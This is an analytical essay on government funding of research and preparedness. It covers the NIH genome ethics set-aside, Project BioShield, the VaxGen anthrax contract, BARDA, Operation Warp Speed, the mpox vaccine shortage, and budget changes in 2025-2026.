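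Grantees had a good deal of independence, because reviewers and universities stood between them and the institute, but they had less direct influence on policy than the working group. The working group was much less independent because the director controlled its membership and money. He also cared more about its statements, since they looked official.

### Getting the findings used

The programme's best-documented influence is on how geneticists treat the people they study. At a conference it funded in 1991, scientists and patients raised questions about research on families with inherited diseases, such as whether a researcher may recruit someone through a cousin and whether relatives should see early results. At a second meeting, in 1992, it became clear that research teams had come up with their own, contradictory answers. NIH officials then brought geneticists and ELSI grantees together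 to write new guidance, which went to every American board that reviews research on human subjects. A patients' alliance rewrote the guidance as questions to ask researchers and sent it to about 200 organisations.

The working group had not listed these questions among its priorities. Juengst takes this as support for his un-commission, and it is good evidence that a loose network can notice things a planning body misses. But the decisive step was still official guidance, issued by the NIH office that interprets the rules.

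The programme took much longer to influence patent policy. The 1993 law mentioned patents, but Boyer and McEwen admit that the programme had no major influence on patent policy until after 2004, when it began to fund larger research centres. ELSI findings then informed a report by the health secretary's advisory committee, the kind of policy body that the evaluators had asked for in 1996. That report became part of the evidence in the case where the Supreme Court ruled against Myriad Genetics over its gene patents.

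Dolan and colleagues conclude that a set-aside can serve the public interest by paying for knowledge, since almost no one had studied the social effects of new technologies before this one. They would leave national science policy to agencies outside NIH. They think the programme should not have to prove a direct effect on policy, but that its managers should say who is responsible for taking findings to policymakers. All three authors declare salary support from the programme, so their criticism of NIH's role is more credible than their praise for the research.

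### The 2008 law against genetic discrimination

Supporters most often credit the programme with the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which bars health insurers and employers from discriminating based on genetic information. Benowitz, summarising a retrospective by the programme's staff, writes that ELSI research on discrimination helped lead to the act. Boyer and McEwen call the early research a foundation for it, and Dolan and colleagues list it among the programme's concrete results. All these writers worked for the genome institute or received funding from it.

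The earlier steps are easier to document. They include the change of policy on job applicants and, plausibly, the insurance task force's influence on a 1996 health insurance law. That law, which followed a failed bill containing the task force's proposals, stopped insurers from treating a healthy person's genetic risk as an existing illness.

None of these accounts identifies a study that legislators relied on for the 2008 act, or a clause in it that a grantee drafted. The act came fifteen years after the task force's report, and the programme was never the only body working on the issue. The Office of Technology Assessment and the insurance industry had published their own studies by the early 1990s, and a coalition of patients and lobbyists had formed to press Congress.

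The 2008 act also departs from the task force's advice. The task force had argued that the distinction between genetic and other health information was becoming impossible to defend and that policymakers should abandon it, but Congress based the act on that distinction. The programme probably helped to make genetic discrimination a recognised problem, but the evidence does not show that it shaped Congress's solution, or that Congress would have done nothing without it.

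The staff have also made a more modest claim, which fits the evidence much better. Jean McEwen told Benowitz that the programme's greatest effect had been on how scientists conduct genomics research.

### Cover for the project, or a new field?

Some critics think the programme was never meant to achieve much. Andrews reported hearing Watson say that he had wanted "a group that would talk and talk and never get anything done", with the former child star Shirley Temple Black in charge. If Watson said it, he may have been joking, and some of his actions suggest that he did want the group to achieve something. He insisted on appointing Jonathan Beckwith, a biologist sceptical of the genome project, and urged the working group to seek money for the cystic fibrosis studies.

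The programme helped the project politically. Watson warned the DOE that Congress would "chop your head off" if the department did not fund ethics research, and some observers called the set-aside an unavoidable political tax. But a programme can protect a project politically and still do useful work. A more serious criticism would be that the funding kept critics quiet, but the grantees' publications suggest that it did not. The research also counted against a proposed sequel, the Human Genome Diversity Project, which would have collected DNA from 500 isolated indigenous populations. At a workshop in 1993, a historian with an ELSI grant correctly predicted political opposition from developing countries, and both NIH and the DOE declined to go ahead. There is no comparable case of the programme holding back the Human Genome Project itself, apart from the delay over donors.

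Defenders of the ELSI programme reply that it created a field of study. Anstice and Kaufman (2024), in *Analysis of the Impact of NHGRI's Centers for Excellence in ELSI Research*, compared the 11 large centres that the institute funded between 2004 and 2024 with 81 ordinary ELSI grants, and followed the careers of 152 trainees. About 24% of the trainees later won NIH grants for ELSI research, and another 34% worked in related fields. The centres produced 518 papers, which other publications had cited 13,661 times. Policy documents had mentioned them 114 times.

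These figures support the claim that a field exists, but they are weaker evidence of its value. The evaluators worked for the institute that had funded the centres, chosen many of the trainees for awards and then given some of them further grants, so part of this success reflects the institute's approval of its own choices. A policy document can also mention a paper without anybody acting on it. Anstice and Kaufman acknowledge that NIH had not required an evaluation while the centres were running, which limited what they could measure afterwards.

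Imitation by other governments is more independent evidence. In 2004, a Dutch genomics initiative reserved 5% of its budget for similar work, and some Norwegian research programmes allocate 2 to 5%. *Adapt or perish?* (Zwart, Landeweerd and van Rooij, 2014) recounts that the European version of 1994 borrowed from the American model but tried to avoid some of its restrictions.

### The programme in 2025 and 2026

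The programme has continued through a difficult period for its parent institute. Eric Green, who had led the institute since 2009, left amid mass federal layoffs, according to Fierce Biotech's *Director of National Human Genome Research Institute departs*. In May 2026 the institute still had an acting director, Carolyn Hutter. Her *Director's Update* (2026) gives the institute's budget for the 2026 fiscal year as $663.2 million and the president's request for 2027 as $620 million, a cut of about 6.5%. It gives no separate figure for ELSI. If the institute's outside grants have stayed near their 2021 level of $437 million, the legal minimum for ELSI would be about $22 million a year.

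Kim (2026), in *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show*, reports that experts think NIH's overall budget hides deeper disruption for the researchers it supports. The 1993 law protects the ELSI programme's share of the money, but not the people and services around it. According to NHGRI's *Genomics and Society Working Group Annual Report to Council* (2026), the institute had lost its communications staff, could not update its website and did not know whether it would keep the site. The programme's advisers suggested publishing its research priorities in journals instead, and reaching researchers through professional societies' mailing lists. They also asked for clearer definitions of the administration's priorities, because universities were interpreting the rules on health disparities research differently.

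NHGRI continues to award grants. It planned to renew its call for proposals in May 2026 with few changes, offering up to three years of funding for exploratory projects and up to five for larger ones. It also funds ethics research within a consortium that explores machine-learning tools for predicting disease from genetic variants. Staff have reviewed more than 600 projects from the programme's 35 years to look for neglected topics. The advisers still thought it essential for the institute to tell researchers that it valued their work and had money to fund it.

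## Paying for medical defences that have no ordinary buyer

The ELSI scholars already wanted to do the research that NIH paid for, so a grant was enough to get it done. But a drug company usually has more profitable uses for its scientists and factories than making a treatment for anthrax. Natural outbreaks of diseases like anthrax are rare, attacks are rarer still, and the only large customer is likely to be a government.

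The work is also expensive and usually fails. Kadlec (2013), a former White House adviser on biodefence, writes in *Renewing the Project BioShield Act* that developing a new vaccine or drug can cost $1 billion or more and take ten years or longer. Even at the 50 largest drug companies, only about one candidate in six gets through all three phases of human trials. About two-thirds of failures come in the third phase or later, when the company has already spent most of the money. Before starting, according to Kadlec, a company also wants to know how much the government will buy, whether Congress will provide the money, who will pay if the product injures someone, and how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will judge a medicine that researchers can test only on infected animals.

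### A firm's expected return

If a product fails, the government bears the cost under push funding and the firm bears it under pull funding.

Suppose that a vaccine costs $200 million to develop and has a one in four chance of working. Without a government promise, it will sell only if there is an attack, which has a 5% chance of happening while the vaccine is on the market. The firm would then earn $1 billion after production costs. Its expected return is

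chance that the vaccine works × expected earnings if it works − the firm's own development costs

| Arrangement | Calculation ($ million) | Expected return ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| No government help | 0.25 × 0.05 × 1,000 − 200 | −187.5 |
| Push: government pays three-quarters of development | 0.25 × 0.05 × 1,000 − 50 | −37.5 |
| Pull: government promises a purchase worth $1 billion to the firm | 0.25 × 1,000 − 200 | +50 |
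| Both: government pays half of development and promises a purchase worth $600 million | 0.25 × 600 − 100 | +50 |

The last two arrangements cost the government the same on average, $250 million plus production costs. But if the vaccine fails, the firm loses $200 million under the pull arrangement and $100 million under the mixed one. A large company with many products can absorb either loss, but a small one has to persuade investors to put up the money and may go bankrupt if the vaccine fails.

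The pull arrangement also depends heavily on the odds of success and on how long the firm has to wait for payment. If those odds are one in eight, the same promise leaves the firm with an expected loss of $75 million, and the government would have to offer $1.6 billion for the firm to break even. If the firm spends its money now, gets paid in eight years and needs a 10% annual return, the promised $1 billion is worth only about $470 million today, so the firm would do better to refuse even at the original odds.

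### How Project BioShield worked

Project BioShield was a pull programme. As the Congressional Research Service and Kadlec describe it, a purchase went through five steps.

1. Congress provided the money in advance. It appropriated $5.593 billion for the ten fiscal years from 2004 to 2013, so that companies would not have to depend on a new vote every year, although later Congresses took back or redirected about 40% of it.
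2. The Department of Homeland Security determined that a particular agent, such as anthrax or smallpox, was a "material threat" to national security. Without this finding, nobody could use BioShield money against it.
3. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) decided that the country needed a countermeasure and looked at what was already available. The two departments then sought approval from the president, who later delegated the decision to the White House budget director.
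4. HHS signed a contract that fixed the quantity and the price, up to eight years before it expected the product to be ready. Congress later extended this to ten years.
5. The company delivered the product to the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of emergency medicines, and HHS paid for it. Under the original law, HHS could advance no more than 10% of the contract's value.

HHS could buy a product that the FDA had not yet approved, if the data suggested that it would qualify within the period the law allowed. The act also let the government authorise unapproved products for use in an emergency. These provisions were meant to save time, but they created uncertainty about the standard a product had to meet. Companies knew roughly what the FDA required for a full licence, but nobody had yet worked out what it would require for emergency authorisation.

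### The VaxGen contract

The United States already had a licensed anthrax vaccine, BioThrax, but it took six doses over 18 months and then a booster every year. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the NIH institute for infectious diseases, NIAID, wanted a vaccine that needed no more than three doses. It paid two companies to start developing one. In November 2004 HHS awarded one of them, a small Californian company called VaxGen, the first BioShield contract. VaxGen was to supply 75 million doses for $877.5 million, with the first 25 million due within two years.

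*Project BioShield* (Rhodes, 2007), which presented the findings of a GAO investigation to the Senate, reported that VaxGen was at least a year from finishing phase 2 trials when it won its vaccine contract. The company was still checking whether the vaccine would remain stable in storage. HHS had no objective way to judge how mature a product was. One HHS official put the chance of success at 80% to 90%, while a key VaxGen official put it at 10% to 15%. On the VaxGen official's estimate, the contract's expected revenue was only about $90 million to $130 million, before the cost of making the vaccine. NIAID officials also thought it was too early to buy the vaccine.

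VaxGen accepted because it expected HHS to be flexible about the deadline. HHS eventually allowed another two years, but VaxGen's more serious problem was money. HHS would pay only on delivery and refused the company's request for an advance. NIAID had also cancelled several milestones in its own development contracts after HHS agreed to buy the vaccine. VaxGen, which never had more than 120 staff, had to find investors who would pay to stabilise the vaccine. NIAID officials told GAO that they had offered to fund outside experts and that VaxGen had declined the offer. VaxGen officials said that NIAID had refused to fund the work the experts recommended.

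No one knew exactly what VaxGen had to deliver. The contract asked for data to support "contingency use", a phrase that FDA officials said they did not use for such products. The FDA published its draft guidance on emergency use in June 2005, seven months after HHS signed the contract. NIAID had assumed that a product about 30% of the way to a licence would be acceptable, but it read the guidance as requiring 85% to 90%.

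The FDA had a good reason to ask for more. Doctors may reasonably give a poorly tested drug to a few people in mortal danger, but giving one to millions of healthy people requires much better evidence of safety. The agencies and VaxGen did not settle how the vaccine would be used until late 2005, when the company was already preparing its next trial. By then HHS had begun buying BioThrax as a stopgap. The FDA told VaxGen that its vaccine would be used only after the BioThrax ran out, which VaxGen thought raised the standard again.

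In November 2006 the FDA stopped the next trial from starting because it doubted the vaccine was stable enough. HHS cancelled the contract the following month. VaxGen kept about $2 million, which it had spent on security improvements HHS required. Pull funding had protected taxpayers as intended, but five years after the attacks the country still had no new anthrax vaccine.

Clearer requirements might not have saved this vaccine, because its instability was a technical problem. But they would have let the company and its investors estimate the cost of the work before taking it on. GAO also worried about other companies, which had begun to doubt that the government could say what it wanted.

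### BARDA and the middle of development

Drug developers call the later stages of development the "valley of death", because costs rise steeply and many small companies run out of money. NIH paid for early research and BioShield paid for finished products, but neither paid for most of the work in between. In 2006 Congress created BARDA to fund that work.

BARDA could pay a company for specified development work, such as trials or manufacturing improvements. Once there was enough evidence to support emergency use, it could move the product to a BioShield purchase contract. The same law allowed up to half of a purchase contract's value to be paid at milestones before delivery. This arrangement combined push and pull funding, as in the last row of the example above.

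At an event transcribed in CSIS's *Twenty Years of Project BioShield* (2024), BARDA director Gary Disbrow said that the early fixed-price contracts had put all the development risk on companies, which he thought was why large ones stayed away. When a product ran into trouble, its developer could not raise private money to fix it. He called the 2006 law the biggest boost to BioShield's success. Disbrow was praising the law that created his agency, but GAO had described the same problem at VaxGen before BARDA had any results to defend.

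By 2014 HHS had signed BioShield contracts for 11 products besides VaxGen's, including almost 29 million doses of BioThrax, 24 million doses of a new smallpox vaccine and 200,000 doses of a botulism antitoxin. HHS had not yet used BioShield to buy anything against plague or Ebola, although both were listed as material threats. Ten years later, according to the CSIS discussion, 27 of the 37 projects BioShield had supported had supplied the stockpile, and the FDA had approved 22 products. This record is much better than the VaxGen contract suggested. Most of these products have never been needed against the attacks they were meant for, so their approval rests partly on animal tests.

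Spending also continues after the first purchase, because medicines expire and have to be replaced. Rhodes warned that, from 2008, more than $100 million worth of BioThrax would go to waste each year. The Defense Department used large quantities of the same vaccine for its troops, so HHS could have passed older doses to the military and replaced them with new ones. The two departments had discussed this in 2004 but had not agreed on how to transfer the money or who would cover the manufacturer's liability.

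### Factories on standby

A government can't stockpile a vaccine for a new disease before one exists, so it may want to reserve the capacity to make one. In 2012 HHS set up three manufacturing centres that were supposed to produce vaccines and drugs quickly in a pandemic. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) reports that when COVID-19 arrived, HHS paid the centres to reserve space for large-scale production, but they struggled to make products reliably. One eventually shut down because of cross-contamination.

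An internal HHS review blamed a lack of regular work. Before the pandemic, HHS had paid the centres to make only small batches for other manufacturers. It had no dedicated budget to keep them busy, and few outside companies wanted to use them. Their staff therefore had little practice at the large-scale production they were supposed to start in an emergency. Disbrow distinguished at CSIS between capacity, which is a building and tanks, and capability, which is the people who can start manufacturing immediately.

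HHS replaced the centres with a consortium of manufacturers called BioMaP. In 2023 GAO warned that the new programme had no sustainable source of funding, and HHS officials had said they had only half the contracting staff they needed. GAO has since accepted that HHS carried out its recommendation on managing risks, and in May 2026 BARDA showed GAO the tool that BioMaP's managers use to track those risks. Better records should help managers notice an idle factory, but its staff still need regular production to stay in practice.

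### Operation Warp Speed

The United States got its COVID-19 vaccines through Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between HHS and the Defense Department that began in May 2020. Officials backed six companies. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) explains that officials chose vaccines that worked in different ways so that one technical problem would not stop them all. GAO's *COVID-19* (2021) reports that each company's first production award was for 100 million doses.

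| Company | First production award | When the government paid | Emergency authorisation by 27 March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | $1.95 billion | On delivery, after authorisation | 11 December 2020 |
| Moderna | $1.2 billion | At milestones | 18 December 2020 |
| Janssen | $1 billion | At milestones | 27 February 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | $1.2 billion | At milestones | None |
| Novavax | $1.6 billion | At milestones | None |
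| Sanofi | $1.8 billion | At milestones | None |

Pfizer's contract was almost pure pull funding. The US government paid nothing towards development and would have owed nothing if the vaccine had failed. Moderna had both kinds of support. In April 2020 HHS gave it $430 million for trials and other development, and the August production contract paid it as the work progressed. Moderna could also earn $3 a dose on top of the basic $12.25 if the FDA authorised the vaccine by the end of January 2021.

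Under the milestone contracts, the government paid companies to produce vaccines during the trials, before anyone knew whether they would work. It expected some to fail and accepted that it might pay for doses nobody could use. By late March 2021, the three companies without an authorised vaccine had production awards worth $4.6 billion.

Push funding also gave officials more control. Unlike Pfizer, the five companies that took development money let government staff into their factories to watch for problems and agreed that another manufacturer could take over if they abandoned production.

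The purchase contracts came after years of research on the underlying technology. In 2013 the Defense Department's research agency awarded Moderna up to $24.6 million to work on vaccines made from messenger RNA, which carries instructions for making part of a virus. Government scientists also contributed to Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine. GAO did not have enough information to work out how much of the technology came from public money. Without earlier research, even a very large government order in 2020 could not have produced a new kind of vaccine in nine months.

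The FDA authorised Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines a week apart, so the results do not show that one way of paying was faster. They are also weak evidence about rare diseases, because Pfizer could afford its own trials and almost every government wanted a COVID-19 vaccine in 2020. A company working on an anthrax vaccine has one likely customer and may never see an outbreak.

### The smallpox vaccine in the mpox outbreak

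The 2022 outbreak of mpox, a disease related to smallpox, tested whether an existing vaccine could be made available in time. The vaccine, Jynneos, protects against both diseases. The FDA notes that the Danish company Bavarian Nordic originally developed it for use in a smallpox attack, to protect people with weak immune systems and others who could not safely take the older vaccine. HHS says it invested $1.94 billion in Jynneos over two decades and that the vaccine would not exist without that money.

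Massachusetts reported the first American case on 18 May 2022. According to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2024), the stockpile then had 2,400 doses available, enough for 1,200 people.

Most of the earlier supply had expired. Becker's Hospital Review, citing a New York Times investigation, puts the loss by 2017 at about 28 million doses. That figure may be too high, since BioShield contracts up to 2013 covered only 24 million. Officials had chosen to fund a freeze-dried version with a longer shelf life instead of replacing the old doses, but the FDA had still not approved it in 2022.

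The government also owned bulk vaccine, which Bavarian Nordic had to put into vials before use. Sources quoted in the Washington Examiner's *How badly did Biden botch monkeypox response?* said HHS was slow to request this. In July, Medical Xpress (2022) reported that another 786,000 finished doses were waiting for the FDA to certify a new factory, and that Bavarian Nordic had planned an inspection for the autumn but brought it forward when the outbreak began.

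The FDA certified the factory in late July, and cases peaked in early August. On 9 August the FDA allowed doctors to inject the vaccine into the skin. This took only a fifth of the usual dose, so the supply could treat more people. HHS had ordered five million more doses in July, but half of them would not begin to arrive until 2023, according to Medical Laboratory Observer (2022). By November 2023 the United States had recorded 31,277 cases and 55 deaths.

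HHS officials told GAO they had intended the limited stock of Jynneos for a national security emergency or for certain people at high risk. The government also had far more of the older smallpox vaccine, but it has more side effects and doctors do not recommend it for people with HIV, whom mpox affected disproportionately. The shortage was a failure even by the programme's original purpose, because 2,400 doses of Jynneos would have been just as inadequate for people with weak immune systems after a smallpox attack. Still, the years of investment made more than a million doses available within about three months of the first case, which would have been impossible if development had started in May.

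Other countries had even less. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, reports that African countries, including those where mpox regularly occurs, obtained no doses during the 2022 outbreak. Disbrow said that Bavarian Nordic had built enough capacity for the American order and had no reason to build more, because no other government had promised to keep buying. Later, price became the main obstacle. Whiteman's *Mpox Vaccine Shortfall* (2025), a report for Public Citizen, found that UNICEF, the UN children's agency, could not afford about 350,000 of the million doses covered by its supply agreement.

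The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) is the nearest international equivalent to BARDA. Governments and foundations launched it in 2017, after the West African Ebola epidemic, to pay for vaccines against diseases such as Lassa fever that offer companies little profit. It relies mainly on push funding, so somebody else usually has to buy the finished vaccine. Disbrow gave Merck's Ebola vaccine as an example of how this can work. BARDA had supported its development, and Gavi, which helps poorer countries obtain vaccines, helped establish an international stockpile. The additional demand helped Merck keep making the vaccine.

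### Choosing how to pay

Pull funding depends mainly on whether the buyer can specify the product in advance. A specification is good enough if an independent tester could use it to decide whether the firm has earned its money. "A vaccine that the FDA has authorised for emergency use" met this standard in 2020 because the FDA had published guidance on what it would require. In 2004, HHS officials expected the FDA to define a "usable product" later, which meant VaxGen had agreed a fixed price for an unknown amount of work.

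If the buyer cannot yet write such a specification, push funding is the better choice. In 2013 the Defense Department could not have ordered a COVID-19 vaccine, but it could pay Moderna to find out what messenger RNA could do. Researchers may keep asking for money without getting closer to a usable product, so the funder needs to review the work and be willing to stop paying.

Even with a clear specification, a purchase promise may fail if the work takes a long time and the firm is short of money. VaxGen, unlike Pfizer, could not afford to wait for payment. Milestone payments suit firms like VaxGen if each milestone resolves a real uncertainty, such as whether the vaccine remains stable in storage. They also let the buyer stop before paying the full price.

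The specification must also cover how people will use the product. The Jynneos contracts produced a vaccine that worked, but the government needed to be able, in any year, to get a certain number of usable doses within weeks of an outbreak. For that, it would have had to pay to replace expired stock, fill vials and have factories inspected before the emergency. Similarly, instead of paying a standby factory only to reserve space, a government could pay for regular production and require the operator to show, in a drill, how many acceptable doses it can make in a month.

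## Keeping a programme funded between crises

Stockpiles and standby factories need money every year, but governments are most willing to provide it just after a crisis. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) is the part of HHS that runs BARDA and the Strategic National Stockpile. Its *Never Forget. Always Prepare* (2026) recounts how Congress passed a series of preparedness laws between 2002 and 2006, after the attacks of September 2001 and then Hurricane Katrina. How long the funding lasts depends partly on how Congress provides it and partly on whether anyone needs the results in years without a crisis.

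### Seismic research after its first decade

The Defense Department spent $202 million on seismology before 1970, or roughly $2 billion in 2024 dollars. Much of this went to building and running arrays of seismometers. The National Research Council lists ARPA's seismic research budget for each year from 1970 to 1987. The table converts some of these figures using the US consumer price index.

| Year | Budget ($ million) | In 2024 dollars ($ million) |
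|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 31 | 250 |
| 1975 | 9 | 52 |
| 1979 | 8 | 35 |
| 1982 | 18 | 59 |
| 1987 | 16 | 44 |

Some of the fall was reasonable, because by 1970 ARPA had built its largest arrays and seismologists had a working method for identifying explosions. University funding also held up better than the total, at about $6 million a year from ARPA until 1983. But that sum did not rise with inflation, so it lost about three-fifths of its value between 1970 and 1983 without anyone having to propose a cut.

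After 1983 ARPA spent a growing share of its budget on regional arrays and computer systems. In 1990 Congress took some of ARPA's money to create a separate university programme under the Air Force's research office. From 1993 to 1996 the office awarded $3.3 million a year, but the programme had budget difficulties every year and many leading seismologists chose not to take part. The programme still made 57 awards, which kept some university research going.

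The National Academies' *U.S. Research Infrastructure*, a chapter of the same 1997 study, explains that unstable funding does lasting damage because researchers can't make steady progress, so the best of them move to other fields and young scientists never enter. The panel wanted a commitment of several years, with "firewalls" to stop urgent and expensive systems work from squeezing out basic research. The seismologists who stayed away had already shown that the problem was real, so the case doesn't rest only on the word of experts, who rarely recommend spending less on their own subject.

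The United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but funding for outside research was set to fall from about $12 million that year to about $8.8 million in 1997. Researchers also had more to study, because the treaty's monitoring network would use other methods besides seismology.

A core of the work survived because the Air Force centre that monitors foreign tests needed it regardless of how treaty negotiations were going. The table does not include the centre's own operating budget. The centre reviewed grant proposals for relevance and in 1995 contributed $2.74 million of the $11.3 million research budget at an Air Force laboratory. It also hired several seismologists while under orders to cut staff, which helped it adopt new methods faster. However, it could not make up for the lost research money, and its contribution to the laboratory fell to $1.74 million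 the next year.

### BioShield's ten-year advance

The Congressional Research Service breaks down the $2.291 billion that later Congresses removed from Project BioShield's ten-year advance of $5.593 billion.

| Use of the money removed, 2004–2013 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Advanced development of countermeasures, through BARDA | 1,825 |
| Basic research at NIAID | 304 |
| Pandemic influenza | 137 |
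| Cancelled outright | 25 |

Nearly all of it therefore stayed in preparedness, and about 80% went to developing products that BioShield might later buy. HHS had been committing only about $330 million a year to purchases, while Congress had planned for $560 million. The transfers to BARDA made sense because there was money to buy finished products but too little to finish developing them. They also showed companies that a ten-year promise did not bind later Congresses.

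The advance ran out in 2013 and Congress switched to annual votes. It authorised up to $2.8 billion for BioShield over the next five years but provided only $1.525 billion in the first four. *Budgeting for Medical Countermeasures* (Daschle, Gregg and colleagues, 2018), a paper by two former senators and staff of the Bipartisan Policy Center, describes the effect on contracts. Under the advance, a contract could cover a purchase and all the late-stage work needed for FDA approval. Afterwards BARDA could usually commit to only part of that work, and the rest depended on future appropriations. The paper's source for this was Gary Disbrow, then a senior BARDA official, who knew the contracts well but also had an interest in more secure funding.

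Annual funding made the programme's budget less predictable, which matters to a company planning ten years of work, but it did not make the budget smaller. In 2024 dollars, the original advance was worth about $815 million a year (converted from mid-decade prices), while BioShield and BARDA together received about $890 million in 2014 and $1.84 billion in 2024.

The Congressional Research Service notes that the Defense Department and NASA manage complex multi-year purchases with annual appropriations. Congress also allowed HHS to keep its 2014 BioShield money until it was spent, which helped in years when no product was ready. The comparison with defence is imperfect, though, because many arms manufacturers depend on the government and most drug companies do not.

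### Shortfalls in the stockpile

In 2022 GAO compared the Strategic National Stockpile's inventory with the quantities that government experts had recommended in 2016. The stockpile held most of the recommended types of countermeasure, but often in smaller quantities than recommended. Two HHS advisory bodies had warned in 2013 that the stockpile was acquiring "unfunded requirements" as its responsibilities grew.

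In most years since 2009, Congress had provided at least as much for the stockpile as the president requested, so it was not the main obstacle. HHS officials told GAO that the requests did not always reflect what the stockpile needed, because it had to compete with the department's other priorities.

HHS also failed to complete its required annual reviews of the stockpile in 2017, 2018 and 2019. It was reorganising the expert group that guided the reviews, and nobody was responsible for finishing them. Officials therefore based their purchases for 2020 to 2022 largely on the 2016 review.

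More recently, ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) estimated that developing, buying and storing countermeasures would cost $66.9 billion from 2025 to 2029, which is $33.5 billion more than HHS would receive if funding stayed at the level the president proposed for 2026. The gap is probably overstated, because the agencies didn't weigh their needs against other uses of public money, and Congress gave ASPR more for 2026 than the president had proposed.

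Two finished products have moved from BioShield to the stockpile's own budget, and up to 11 more are due to follow by 2029, but that budget has not kept pace. If the stockpile cannot buy a medicine that has no other market, its maker may stop producing it and the government may lose its investment.

### The end of PREDICT

The US Agency for International Development started PREDICT in 2009 to search for dangerous viruses in wild animals and to train laboratories abroad to detect them. The project cost about $200 million over ten years. Its second five-year term ended in September 2019, about three months before China reported the first cases of COVID-19. In April 2020 the agency gave it a six-month emergency extension.

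Another year of work would probably not have prevented the pandemic, since PREDICT had operated in China for years without finding the virus. But a government that values surveillance needs to keep it going. A fixed-term project ends unless somebody renews it, and PREDICT had no user like the Air Force centre, which needed new data every day.

### Cuts and reorganisations in 2025 and 2026

Many provisions of the main preparedness law, the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, expired in September 2023. Congress extended several of them until 30 September 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Renewal was still only a proposal on 24 November 2026, when the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan announced that two House members had introduced a new bill (*Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act*, 2026). BARDA and BioShield kept receiving money because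 their own legal authority has no end date.

The Trump administration has also tried to shrink ASPR and move some of its programmes elsewhere. For 2026 it requested $2.826 billion for the agency, but Congress provided $3.693 billion, slightly more than the year before. ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026) requests $3.337 billion for 2027. The request would cut BARDA from $1.05 billion to $760 million and BioShield from $850 million to $725 million, and end $240 million of grants that help hospitals prepare for emergencies. The "Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense" budget line would grow from $2.4 million to $327 million, but the money would maintain a reserve of ingredients for essential medicines.

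HHS has made some of the largest changes without waiting for Congress. In May 2025 it revoked a contract worth nearly $600 million for Moderna to develop a bird flu vaccine (The Cancer Letter, *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*). On 5 August HHS announced that BARDA would end 22 messenger RNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, but let a few final-stage contracts finish.

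Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said that these vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections" and that the money would go to other kinds of vaccine. His objection concerns infection, but the main benefit of the COVID-19 vaccines was to prevent severe illness and death. It also leaves out how quickly mRNA vaccines can be developed, which matters most against a new disease. In *Why Defunding mRNA Vaccine Research Is a Catastrophic Mistake*, Madad calls the decision a dangerous reversal of scientific progress.

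Even if Congress had appropriated BARDA's money ten years in advance, the projects would still have been vulnerable, because the department that managed the money had changed its mind about them.

### Choosing an arrangement

A legally fixed share of the budget suits research attached to a larger programme that is likely to continue. The genome institute's 5% rule has lasted since 1993. But the funding shrinks when the parent budget does, and a standalone programme has no parent budget to share.

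An advance appropriation is most useful when a company has to invest for years before it can sell anything, but the longer an advance lasts, the more chances later Congresses have to spend it on something else. Advances are also hard to obtain. Congress's budget rules for 2018 limited most of them to a list of accounts totalling $28.9 billion a year, and waiving the limit took 60 votes in the Senate. Congress had exempted public broadcasting and some veterans' health care, so it could have exempted BioShield too. In its 2024 budget request, HHS asked instead for $20 billion of mandatory preparedness funding over five years, which would not have depended on annual votes, but Congress did not provide it.

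Annual appropriations let legislators respond to new threats and stop paying for failures. Annual funding can also grow, as BARDA's budget has. The risk is that funding gradually declines as people forget the original danger. Cooperative Threat Reduction has survived on annual votes, but after inflation its 2026 budget is worth less than a third of the $400 million Congress allowed in 1992.

Emergency money is an unreliable way to fund permanent work. HHS used $6.1 billion of COVID-19 relief to fill the Strategic National Stockpile, mostly with ventilators and protective equipment, and must now maintain or replace all of it. In March 2024 Congress took back $4.3 billion of unspent COVID-19 funds. The same package raised the stockpile's regular budget by only $15 million (Axios, 2024).

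A programme with a regular user has a defender who will notice at once if its output stops. This works well for monitoring, which produces something useful every day, but less well for a vaccine that may never be needed. The user may also favour quick improvements to its existing system over research that could replace that system. For seismology, the best arrangement would probably have been a few million dollars a year in university grants, guaranteed for several years and adjusted for inflation, alongside the Air Force centre's own budget.

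### The case against protected money

A legislature that guarantees funding for work on one danger may still be paying for it after another danger has become more urgent. The people who receive the money also have a strong incentive to say that the first danger remains serious.

The stockpile shows how this can happen even without a legal guarantee. From 2015 to 2021, HHS committed about $4.8 billion of its regular and Ebola funds to buying countermeasures. About three-quarters went to anthrax and smallpox, and no more than about $6 million to protective equipment such as masks and gowns. In 2020, the country quickly needed more of this equipment than the stockpile held.

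Officials made these purchases partly because medicines against anthrax and smallpox already existed, and stocks expired and had to be replaced. HHS also spent $1.7 billion on four products from a single manufacturer whose main customer was the US government. HHS's 2016 review had recommended buying them to keep the production lines open. Each reason was sensible, but together the purchases left little money for anything new. Spending on an old danger is not always wasted, though, since the smallpox vaccine also proved useful against mpox.

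Congress can reduce the problem by protecting a programme's total budget for a fixed term and letting managers move money between threats. It did something similar in 2013, when it allowed the health secretary to transfer up to $1.4 billion from BioShield to BARDA over five years if the secretary notified Congress. Using this flexibility well depends on an honest review of which threats matter most, but HHS failed to complete the stockpile's reviews three years in a row.

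### Early signs of lost support

Programmes are often in trouble before their budgets fall. The stockpile's annual reviews stopped in 2017, while its appropriations were rising. The law requires ASPR to update its five-year countermeasures budget by 15 March each year, but no edition appeared between March 2024 and July 2026. Plans are easy to neglect because nobody outside the programme suffers immediately when they lapse.

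Other signs are that leading researchers stop applying for grants, as the seismologists did in the 1990s, that companies get contracts covering only the next stage of the work, and that managers start asking for less than they think they need. A lapse in the authorising law is a weaker sign, since funding for BARDA and BioShield rose after their authorisation expired in 2023.

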